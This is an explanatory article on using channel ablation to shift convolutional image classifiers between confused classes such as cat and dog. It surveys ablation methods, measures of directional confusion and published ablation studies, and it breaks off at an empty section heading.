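# Channel ablation as a way to steer image classifiers between confused classes

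## Channels, ablation and class confusion

In channel ablation, a researcher switches off one or more of a trained image classifier's internal pattern detectors, known as channels, then runs the same images through the network again and records which predictions change. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to neuroscience experiments in which researchers damaged neural tissue in a controlled way and observed how well the brain still performed a given task.

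A classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. If some channels push the cat image towards "dog", removing them might correct the prediction to "cat". Whether this works depends on what a channel is and how its values affect the final prediction.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A convolutional network receives a 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph of a cat as a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses an image of this size to explain the network's first layer. That layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, 5 × 5 × 3 in the lecture's example. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the filter's 75 weights by the corresponding number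 in the patch, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The result is an activation, a single number that is high when the patch resembles the filter's pattern.

The filter then moves one pixel and the calculation repeats. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 image at 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions in each direction, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of activations. This grid is called a channel (also "feature map" or "activation map"), and each filter produces one, so six filters produce six channels.

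A second convolutional layer takes those six channels as input. In the lecture, it has ten filters of size 5 × 5 × 6 and produces ten channels of 24 × 24. Each filter has a depth of 6 because it spans the full depth of its input. Each second-layer channel therefore draws on all six first-layer channels, and a change to one of the six can spread to everything after it. First-layer filters often learn to detect edges at a certain angle or contrasts between colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

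Two simpler operations sit between the convolutions. ReLU replaces every negative activation with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks the grids, most commonly by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. According to slides from UNC Charlotte, this discards 75% of the activations but leaves the number of channels unchanged. In an example from TU Delft, pooling reduces twelve 32 × 32 channels to twelve 16 × 16 channels, and a last layer turns these into ten numbers, one per class.

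Those ten numbers are the logits, the scores that the classifier gives to the classes. In many modern networks the last step is short. The network averages each channel of the last convolutional layer into one number and takes a weighted sum. Writing $a_c$ for the average of channel $c$, $w_{k,c}$ for the final weight that connects channel $c$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ for the bias of that class, the logit is

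$$z_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{k,c}\,a_c .$$

The product $w_{k,c}\,a_c$ is the contribution of channel $c$ to class $k$ on this image. A very active channel can contribute almost nothing to "cat" if its weight for "cat" is near zero, and it can lower the "cat" logit if the weight is negative. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which studies the classifier InceptionV1, treats the last layer's effect on the logits as linear but uses an approximation for earlier layers, because further nonlinear steps lie between them and the logits. The logit is also not a simple sum of channel contributions in older networks such as AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers after the last convolution.

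The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

without changing their order. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. It adds a warning that applies directly to ablation: the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make its rivals less likely. If the probability of "cat" goes up after an intervention, the evidence for "cat" may not have moved at all. The logit of "dog" may simply have dropped.

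### Neurons, units and channels

Papers use different words for a channel, which can mislead readers. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron, $\text{layer}_n[x,y,z]$, which is one activation at one position, from a channel, $\text{layer}_n[:,:,z]$, which is the whole grid of activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by contrast, uses "neuron" for the detector itself, which the network evaluates hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use "unit" for both a single unit in a fully connected network and an entire feature map in a convolutional one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also write "unit" in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, while Meyes and colleagues write "filter".

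In their convolutional experiments, all three groups remove whole channels. For a 28 × 28 channel, that means removing 784 activations at once. Removing just one activation would only take away the response to a pattern in one spot, so the channel would still respond to a cat's ear a few pixels to the left. Likewise, a single number for how active a "unit" was on an image has to summarize the whole grid. Morcos and colleagues, for instance, average over all positions before they compare classes.

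### Replacing a channel's values

Switching off a channel means replacing its values, because the next layer expects a full set of input channels. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a notation that makes the choice of replacement explicit. Let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the model's output on image $x$, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the value of the chosen component, here a channel. Then $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,a)$ is the output when that component has the value $a$ instead. The rest of the model is held fixed, so later channels can take different values only because their input has changed. The three common forms of ablation differ only in $a$.

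| Form | What replaces the channel's activations | Output of the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero at every position | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,0)$ |
| Mean ablation | The channel's average over a reference set of images | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}(X')])$ |
| Resample ablation | The channel's activations on another, randomly drawn image $X'$ | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,\mathcal{A}(X'))$ |

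Zero ablation is the most common form of ablation, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). The usual objection is that zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, says there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The objection seems weaker for an image classifier with ReLU, where a channel outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. But it still applies to a channel that is somewhat active on nearly every image, because zeroing that channel would give the later layers an input they have rarely received.

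Mean ablation holds the channel at a typical level and removes only what varies from image to image. The replacement value depends on the reference set, so averaging over all classes gives a different value from averaging over cats and dogs alone. Resample ablation uses values that the channel does produce, but for a different image.

Li and Janson distinguish two effects that any of these replacements can have. The replacement can delete information about the image, and it can also insert information, which they call spoofing. The model then treats the image like some other image, or receives a combination of signals that no training image ever produced. Spoofing is a practical concern when two classes are similar. If a resampled value comes from a dog photograph and the prediction for a cat changes to "dog", the cause may be the dog evidence that the experimenter added rather than the removal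 of cat evidence. Morcos and colleagues chose zero as the replacement value after finding that the mean did more damage to their networks.

Components can also be partly removed. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) sets components to zero in its main method and, as a check, halves their activations.

### Where the change happens, and why nobody retrains

An experimenter can change the activations or the weights that produce them. Morcos and colleagues clamp the activations. *CHIP* (2019), a method for finding which channels matter to which class, adds a layer of gates after each original layer and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weight and bias to zero, and Meyes and colleagues do the same to the filters of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier.

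In a plain network, zeroing a filter's weights and bias has the same effect as zeroing its channel, because the filter then outputs zero at every position. But many networks, including the VGG-19 that Meyes and colleagues used, insert a rescaling step called batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. This step subtracts a stored average and adds a learned offset, so zeroing the filter can leave its channel at a positive constant unless the experimenter also removes the offset.

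Whether a channel is ablated before or after the ReLU can also matter. Zero ablation gives the same result either way, because the ReLU leaves zero unchanged. Mean ablation can give different results, because if the mean of the values before the ReLU is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero and the channel is zero-ablated instead.

After the replacement, the rest of the network runs as before. For example, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks the channels of a network's last feature layer, zeroes a growing share of them on test images of Birman cats, re-runs the frozen final part of the classifier and records the probability of "Birman". Ablating several channels in the same forward pass, as here, is called group ablation. When every channel is zeroed, the final part receives the same input for every photograph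 and so returns the same answer. If that answer happened to be "cat", every cat that the network used to call a dog would count as corrected, but every dog would be misclassified as a cat.

Retraining the network after ablation would also spoil the measurement, because the network learns to compensate for the missing channels and its predictions then reveal little about what those channels did originally. In a separate experiment, Meyes and colleagues ablated 25% of the filters in one of two important layers of VGG-19 and then trained the network further. After a single pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the five highest scores) was back to within one percentage point of the original. They repeated the cycle until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points.

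### Cats called dogs

A confusion matrix shows where a classifier's mistakes go. Each row holds the test images of one true class, each column holds one predicted class (some authors swap the two), and the cells contain counts. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. With invented numbers for 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, part of such a matrix might look like this:

| True class | Called cat | Called dog | Called anything else |
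|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 850 | 110 | 40 |
| Dog | 60 | 900 | 40 |

Cat and dog are a confused pair, meaning that the classifier often mistakes one for the other. The confusion is directional, because the classifier labels 11% of cats as dogs but only 6% of dogs as cats.

Ablating a channel for one of the 110 cats misclassified as dogs can leave the prediction at "dog", change it to "cat", which is correct, or change it to a third class. The outcome depends on how the ablation changes each logit. For example, an image might have logits of 5.0 for dog, 4.6 for cat and 4.1 for deer. Zeroing one channel in the last layer subtracts that channel's contribution from each logit.

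| Contribution removed (dog, cat, deer) | Logits afterwards (dog, cat, deer) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 4.8, 4.5, 4.1 | Dog: no change |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 4.1, 4.4, 4.1 | Cat: a flip within the pair |
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.0 | 3.8, 3.7, 4.1 | Deer: a third class |

In the last row, the channel supports "dog" more than any other class, and removing it lowers the "dog" logit the most, yet the prediction does not change to "cat". The channel also supports "cat", perhaps because it responds to fur or to a muzzle, so removing it leaves an unrelated class with the highest logit.

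*Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, contains a real case of this kind, although it removes regions of the image rather than channels. The classifier ResNet-18 labels a photograph of three bottles and two television monitors "wine bottle". According to the tutorial, the bottles count against the class "monitor", but blacking them out changes the prediction to "desktop computer", with "monitor" fifth. ResNet-18 gave "wine bottle" a probability of only 0.12 on the intact photograph, so its prediction was probably easy to change. The same may be true of an image near the border between two classes.

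Evaluating a flip also requires checking how the ablation affects every other image. An ablation that corrects a misclassified cat also applies to the 900 dogs that the network had right, and any dog it flips to cat is a new error. Meyes and colleagues found both gains and losses in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. Removing one unit raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%, because the damaged network correctly classified some fives that the intact one had missed, but overall accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points.

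Removing part of a network can therefore correct some mistakes, but this alone is not very informative. The experiments bear on the harder question of whether a researcher can choose channels whose removal moves decisions between two similar classes in a predictable direction without making the network's other decisions worse.

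## Measuring the direction of confusion between two classes

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and that it calls 120 of the cats dogs and 70 of the dogs cats. (The counts are invented.) It then mistakes cats for dogs at a rate of 120/1,000 = 0.12 and dogs for cats at a rate of 70/1,000 = 0.07. Writing $f(a \to b)$ for the share of class $a$ that the classifier calls $b$, the directional confusion of the pair is

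$$\Delta(\text{cat},\text{dog}) = f(\text{cat}\to\text{dog}) - f(\text{dog}\to\text{cat}) = 0.12 - 0.07 = 0.05 .$$

A positive value means the classifier mistakes cats for dogs at a higher rate than dogs for cats. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the same difference, under the name Directional Asymmetry Index, for a model that labels emotions in videos. To get each rate, the number of errors has to be divided by the number of test images in the true class. If the test set held 1,000 cats and 500 dogs, 60 errors in each direction would look balanced, even though the classifier mistook 6% of the cats for dogs and 12% of the dogs for cats.

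A difference of 50 images could also be luck, since another 2,000 photographs would give somewhat different counts. A two-proportion test compares the observed difference with how much it would vary if both true rates were equal. That common rate would be about 190/2,000 = 0.095, which gives

$$z = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.095 \times 0.905 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 3.8 .$$

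If the two error rates were really equal, a z this far from zero would occur in about one in 7,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.024 to 0.076, so the direction is clear but the size of the difference is quite uncertain. With only 100 images per class and the same rates (12 errors against 7), z would be 1.2, which is no evidence of a direction.

The test assumes that the researcher picked the pair in advance. A data set with ten classes has 45 pairs, and about two of them would pass the usual threshold (z above 1.96 or below −1.96) by chance. The cat–dog difference in the invented example would still be significant after a correction for 45 comparisons, but a weaker one might not.

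### What a symmetric score leaves out

Many analyses use a single number per pair of classes. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, define the confusion of two classes as the mean of the two error rates, which is (0.12 + 0.07)/2 = 0.095 for the invented pair. The score would also be 0.095 if the classifier made 95 errors each way, or if it called 190 cats dogs and never made the opposite mistake. If ablating a channel turned 120 and 70 errors into 70 and 120, the direction of confusion would reverse but the score would stay the same.

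Tian and colleagues also built DeepInspect, a tool that uses a network's internal activations to predict which classes it confuses. For each class, DeepInspect records how often each neuron's output exceeds 0.5. It then computes the distance between two classes' lists of frequencies. The network tends to confuse classes that are a small distance apart. The rank correlation between distance and confusion was −0.86 in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. In three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, DeepInspect flagged cat and dog, bird and deer, and automobile and truck. The tool seems useful for finding candidate pairs, but the distance between cat and dog is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one error is more common than the other.

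### Humans and networks on sixteen categories

People also make asymmetric comparisons. In a classic psychology finding, they judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the direction of errors in humans and neural networks.

Their main data come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018), which reports twelve experiments, each with a different kind of image distortion, such as blur, noise or rotation. Observers saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as cat, dog, car or bottle. The experiments produced 82,880 human trials. The networks had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 finer classes, so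 to convert their outputs to the same 16 categories, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of the classes in each category and took the category with the highest sum.

Caglar and colleagues turned the responses into confusion matrices, one for each system at each distortion level. With $N_{ij}$ for the number of images of category $i$ that the system called $j$, the error rates are

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} N_{ij'}} .$$

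Breadth is the share of category pairs with any difference between the two directions. For $K$ categories there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 120 when $K = 16$, and

$$f_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|C_{ij}-C_{ji}| > \varepsilon\,\big], \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-12}.$$

Strength is the average size of the difference among the pairs that pass the threshold:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \operatorname{mean}\big\{\,|C_{ij}-C_{ji}| \;:\; i<j,\ |C_{ij}-C_{ji}| > \varepsilon\,\big\}.$$

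The last measure summarizes the whole matrix. If $C_0$ is $C$ with the correct answers on the diagonal set to zero, and $C_0^\top$ is $C_0$ with rows and columns swapped, the normalized Frobenius asymmetry is

$$A_F = \frac{\lVert C_0 - C_0^\top \rVert_F}{\lVert C_0 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 when every confusion is equally common in both directions and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when every confusion goes only one way. For the invented cats and dogs alone it would be about 0.51. Cutting both error rates to a tenth would leave it at 0.51, because it measures how lopsided the errors are and ignores how many there are.

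Breadth, the share of class pairs with asymmetric confusion, averaged 0.712 for humans and 0.535 for networks. But the mean difference between the two directions in an asymmetric pair was smaller for humans (0.042) than for networks (0.141). Multiplying the two averages gives a rough mean difference over all pairs of 0.030 for humans and 0.075 for networks. More than three quarters of the network matrices came from versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images, so the network averages mostly reflect those models. Three ordinary pretrained networks had a breadth of only about 0.45.

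The networks tended to misclassify images from many categories into the same few "sink" classes. The three largest sinks accounted for 63% of all errors in networks and 41% in humans. Each network's main sink changed with the distortion, and each had between 7 and 18 different main sinks across conditions. ResNet-152, for example, misclassified many images as "dog" under one distortion and as "bottle", "chair" and "clock" under another. A channel that pushes images toward a sink under blur may therefore have little to do with the errors under noise, so researchers who select channels on one kind of image should probably test them on others.

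### Robustness training and newer networks

Robustness training brought the Frobenius index down to the human level, both in "specialised" networks trained on a single distortion and in "all-noise" networks trained on a mixture of distortions.

| System | Breadth | Strength | Frobenius asymmetry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.712 | 0.042 | 1.044 | 0.564 |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19 | 0.446–0.457 | within 0.121–0.154 | 1.315–1.339 | 0.497–0.516 |
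| Specialised ResNet-50 | 0.503 | 0.030 | 1.022 | 0.789 |
| All-noise ResNet-50 | 0.583 | 0.025 | 1.007 | 0.775 |

The training made one-way errors weaker without making them as widespread as in humans. Part of the fall in strength is probably due to the robust networks' lower error rates, which leave less room for differences between them. These networks got about 21–23% of images wrong, compared with about 44% for humans. This explanation does not apply to the three ordinary networks, whose one-way errors were about three times as strong as those of humans even though their accuracy did not differ significantly. A larger group of distortion-trained networks also stayed more asymmetric than humans, with an index of 1.210.

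Caglar and colleagues then looked at 15 newer architectures, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and networks trained partly without labels. Every family had a higher Frobenius index than humans. To get enough errors to measure breadth and strength, they pooled the distortion levels within each experiment. Breadth was 0.923 for humans and 0.451 to 0.720 for the network families, while strength was 0.022 for humans and 0.050 to 0.090 for the networks.

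The pooled comparison is less convincing because the human matrices contained about 308 trials per category and the network matrices about 77. More trials reveal small differences, which raises breadth. They also lower strength, since one extra error changes a rate by 0.013 with 77 trials but only by 0.003 with 308. Caglar and colleagues consider the Frobenius index much less sensitive to sparse data. That may be right, but a pair of classes with only one error between them always looks entirely one-way, so sparse data should raise this index too.

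A separate experiment with 1,000 classes compared three networks with simulated confusion matrices that had the same error counts but spread the errors widely. Each class's errors went to the equivalent of 4 to 24 other classes in the real networks and about 46 in the simulations. So the concentration of errors is probably real, although this experiment did not measure direction. Each class had its own few rivals rather than a small set of sinks shared by all classes, which suggests that looking at individual pairs makes sense in large classifiers.

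### Sampling noise in the breadth measure

A threshold of $10^{-12}$ removes only rounding errors, so a difference of one image makes a pair "asymmetric". In most of the experiments, an observer saw only 10 images per category at each distortion level, or about 50 for five observers together. If the true error rate were 5% in both directions, two samples of 50 images would give different counts about 81% of the time, and breadth would include the pair each time. Observers, unlike networks, also failed to answer in about 2% of trials. If the analysis leaves those trials out, two categories can have slightly different totals, and equal error counts then give unequal rates.

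Caglar and colleagues checked the effect of sample size by thinning the pooled human data to the number of trials that one observer completed. The median breadth fell to 0.33, close to the 0.32 for individual observers. They conclude that breadth describes the pooled group and not a single person. The thinned value is also well below the networks' average of 0.535, so the claim that humans have broader confusions depends on humans and networks having similar numbers of trials. The paper describes the data for its main comparison as matched, unlike the data for the newer architectures.

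The strength results are more robust. Each human observer's mean strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, far below the range of 0.121 to 0.154 for the ordinary and distortion-trained networks. The difference between humans and networks also remained when Caglar and colleagues merged the 16 categories into 8, both by meaning and in 50 random ways. But this check reuses the same trials, so it does little to test for sampling noise.

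For a single pair, the two-proportion test avoids most of these problems because it accounts for the number of images. A researcher who wants to steer cat–dog decisions does not need a breadth score over 120 pairs.

### Accuracy and the link to generalization

Caglar and colleagues also tested whether the direction of errors is related to how well a system generalizes. They treated each confusion matrix as a noisy communication line that transmits information about the true category. From each matrix, they estimated a penalty for every possible confusion and computed how much information the system retains at each level of tolerated error. They used the area under the resulting curve as their measure of efficiency.

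Before the analysis controlled for accuracy, greater asymmetry went with lower efficiency in the networks, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.43 for the three ordinary networks and −0.73 for the distortion-trained ones. But a network that makes many mistakes can score badly on both measures. After the analysis controlled for accuracy within each distortion condition, humans and the ordinary networks showed no reliable relationship between asymmetry and efficiency. In the distortion-trained networks, the relationship remained reliable but reversed, so that greater asymmetry went with higher efficiency.

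The evidence that asymmetry is linked to efficiency independently of accuracy comes mainly from simulations. Caglar and colleagues generated artificial systems with either many weak one-way errors or a few strong sinks. After controlling for accuracy, they found that stronger asymmetry raised efficiency in the first kind and lowered it in the second, in all 15 combinations of settings. This shows that the pattern of errors can affect efficiency, but the simulations don't establish that it does in real networks, especially since the method could not recover the directional part of the costs in the simulated sinks.

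Another reason not to average the two directions is that making the matrices symmetric changed the shape of the efficiency curve in the paper. The change was largest for ResNet-152, which had the most concentrated errors of the three systems compared. This result appeared only after rescaling each curve to a common range, so it seems weaker than the differences in strength.

### Why errors might run one way

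At least three mechanisms could produce 120 errors in one direction and 70 in the other, and a network may well combine them.

A classifier may confuse two classes more often in one direction because it leans towards one of them in general. A classifier that overuses "dog" will label too many cats as dogs, but also too many horses and deer, so the lean should show up throughout the "dog" column of the confusion matrix. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* reports that rare emotions were mistaken for common ones much more often than the reverse. The test set had 45 videos for every class, so unequal class sizes in the test data cannot explain the imbalance, and the paper attributes it to how common the emotions are.

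Frequency is not the only source of a lean. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, measured how evenly a system uses its 16 possible answers with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that name category $i$. It is 4 bits if all answers are equally common and 0 if the system always gives the same one. Under strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell close to 0 bits because they answered "bottle" almost every time. The favoured category usually differed between networks and distortions, and it did not simply follow the frequencies in the training data.

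The scoring method may add its own bias. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, and the 16-category task adds up their probabilities. A network that spread its probability over all 1,000 classes would favour "dog" for this reason alone. This might explain some of the "dog" sinks, but it can't explain the "bottle" sinks.

Unequal margins can have the same effect without any general preference for dogs. For each image, take the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, and ignore all other classes. A cat with a negative value becomes a "dog", and a dog with a positive value becomes a "cat". If the values follow bell curves, both of these networks would make about 120 errors on cats and 70 on dogs:

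| Network | Cats: average, spread | Dogs: average, spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.18, 1.00 | −1.48, 1.00 |
| B | +1.50, 1.28 | −1.50, 1.02 |

In network A, cats and dogs have the same standard deviation, but the cats are closer to the border on average, as they would be if the network scored every image slightly too high for "dog". In network B, the two averages are equally far from the border, but the cats have a larger standard deviation, so more of them end up on the wrong side. Adding 0.15 to every "cat" logit in network A would balance the errors at about 92 in each direction but barely reduce the total.

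The classes may also share features unequally. Suppose one channel responds to long muzzles, which most dogs and some cats have, and another to slit pupils, which cats have and dogs do not. Some cats would then produce evidence for "dog", but few dogs would produce evidence for "cat". This is probably the most promising case for ablation, because specific channels carry the misleading evidence. However, removing the muzzle channel would also remove evidence for real dogs. A lean toward "dog" can be harder to remove. If it comes from the last layer's bias for the "dog" logit, no channel carries it, and ablation could only offset it.

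### An early attempt to separate causes

Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 and looked for common patterns in their errors. All six networks confused cats and dogs in both directions, and did the same with cars and trucks. Frogs were misclassified as cats more often than cats were as frogs. Three networks misclassified ships as planes more often than the reverse, while the other three confused them symmetrically. Bennett and Min proposed that two-way confusions come from similar shapes and one-way confusions from irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background.

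Their measure complicates this. They divided the number of images that went from class $i$ to class $j$ by the number of misclassified images in class $i$, rather than by all images in it:

$$v_{j|i} = \frac{n_{i\to j}}{\sum_{k\neq i} n_{i\to k}} .$$

This measure gives the share of a class's errors that go to a particular rival, so it may not match the difference in error rates. VGG16 misclassified 152 of 1,000 cats and 97 of 1,000 dogs. If half of each class's errors went to the other class, the measure would be symmetric, but VGG16 would misclassify 76 cats as dogs and about 49 dogs as cats. MobileNet_V2 misclassified 106 cats and 156 dogs, so under the same assumption it would misclassify 53 cats as dogs and 78 dogs as cats, a difference in the opposite direction.

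The one-way frog errors could come from the same division. VGG16 misclassified only 36 frogs. If, hypothetically, 40% of those went to "cat" and 10% of the misclassified cats went to "frog", the counts would be about 14 and 15. The apparent difference between two-way and one-way pairs might therefore partly disappear with ordinary error rates.

Bennett and Min tried to tell their two causes apart by comparing the network's score for the correct class with its score for the wrong one. A t-test found no significant difference between the two groups of errors. They then made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction, for two ship photographs that VGG16 had labelled "plane". The marked areas lay mostly in the background. After they blacked out boxes around the top 5% of pixels, except those on the ship, VGG16 labelled both images correctly.

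This suggests that the background contributed to these two errors. However, two chosen examples cannot show how often it does so, and the demonstration did not include boxes in random places or photographs of planes. Explaining the direction of the confusion would require photographs of planes, because the background could cause errors on them just as often.

Even if this experiment succeeded, it would locate the cause in the image, not in the network. A confusion matrix provides even less information about the network's internals, because it contains only true classes and predictions. Networks A and B would have the same cat–dog counts even though their logits behave differently, and many combinations of channels could produce either set of logits. To connect a one-way confusion to particular channels, a researcher has to change those channels and compare the two error rates before and after.

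## Removing one channel at a time

The simplest way to steer a classifier between confused classes is to ablate one channel at a time. Most of the experiments that set expectations for this method date from 2018 to 2020. They tested whether a channel that responds mainly to one class matters more to a network than a channel that responds to many. They did not study confused pairs, but the question is relevant to steering because an obvious way to stop a classifier from labeling cats as dogs is to find a channel that responds to dogs and remove it.

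### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues scored how strongly each unit prefers one class with a formula adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

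The index compares one class with all the rest, so it is a poor guide to which channels separate a confused pair. In a ten-class classifier, a channel that averages 3 on cats, 3 on dogs and 0 on every other class has a $\mu_{-\max}$ of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.8, although its average response does not separate cats from dogs. A channel that averages 2 on dogs and 3 on each of the other nine classes has a selectivity of only about 0.02, yet it responds 50% more strongly to cats than to dogs. The index also measures only how active a channel is, not how much it contributes to the classifier's output.

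Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general, and got similar results.

### Selectivity and damage

Morcos and colleagues zeroed one unit at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. Training minimises the loss, which grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. They tested a fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

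In the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero (0.095). Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing the less selective channels tended to do more damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity was unrelated to damage in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, told a wider audience that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

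The same researchers also used cumulative ablation, in which they removed more and more units in random order and tracked the accuracy. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. This is somewhat discouraging for steering, since removing a single channel from a good classifier probably changes little.

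Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suspected that selectivity seemed only weakly linked to importance because units from different layers were ranked together. They ranked the units of small fully connected networks by several measures, including a version of class selectivity, and removed them cumulatively from one end of the ranking. When they ranked all layers together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the most selective units generally hurt performance more than removing random ones.

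This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, but the network can also do without more of them, so pooling the layers makes selectivity look unimportant. This explanation seems incomplete for convolutional networks, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation between selectivity and importance layer by layer and still found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation may account for part of the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that used it.

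### Losses in particular classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the single-unit experiment but recorded the change in accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes such as "bedroom" and "waterfall". The validation sets had 200 images per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet.

One channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points, but no single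 removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

In these networks too, a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but a good predictor of the largest drop in any one class. It was less reliable for predicting which class would suffer most. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to the units of three networks and tested it on two others trained from different random starting weights. The model used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict the worst-hit class. It was right 38% of the time, far above the 0.3% expected from random guessing among 365 classes, but still wrong for most units. Removing a channel that responds mainly to dogs may therefore do the most damage to a different class.

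The largest of 365 changes will tend to look impressive whatever a researcher removes, so the result needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared channels with random directions. At each position in the image, the activations of all channels in a layer form a vector $h$. Removing the direction $r$, a vector of length 1, gives

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r .$$

If $r$ points along one channel, removing the component of the activations along $r$ sets that channel to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If $r$ is random, it changes every channel slightly. Zhou and colleagues removed a random direction by applying a random rotation to the layer, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. Without the zeroing, the two rotations cancel and the predictions don't change.

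Removing single channels caused larger worst-class drops than removing random directions in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. The difference in overall accuracy was much smaller. Subtracting a random direction can leave some channels with negative activations, which never occur after a ReLU, but this should make removing random directions more damaging, so it can't easily explain the result. The comparison shows that single channels carry more class-specific information than arbitrary mixtures of channels.

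How much a class depends on a single channel varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a channel caused smaller accuracy drops in the worst-affected class when the network was trained with batch normalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced these drops even more in the last convolutional layer but increased them in the layer before it. Removing one channel from a newer network may therefore not cause losses as large as 50 points.

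### Dilution and cancellation

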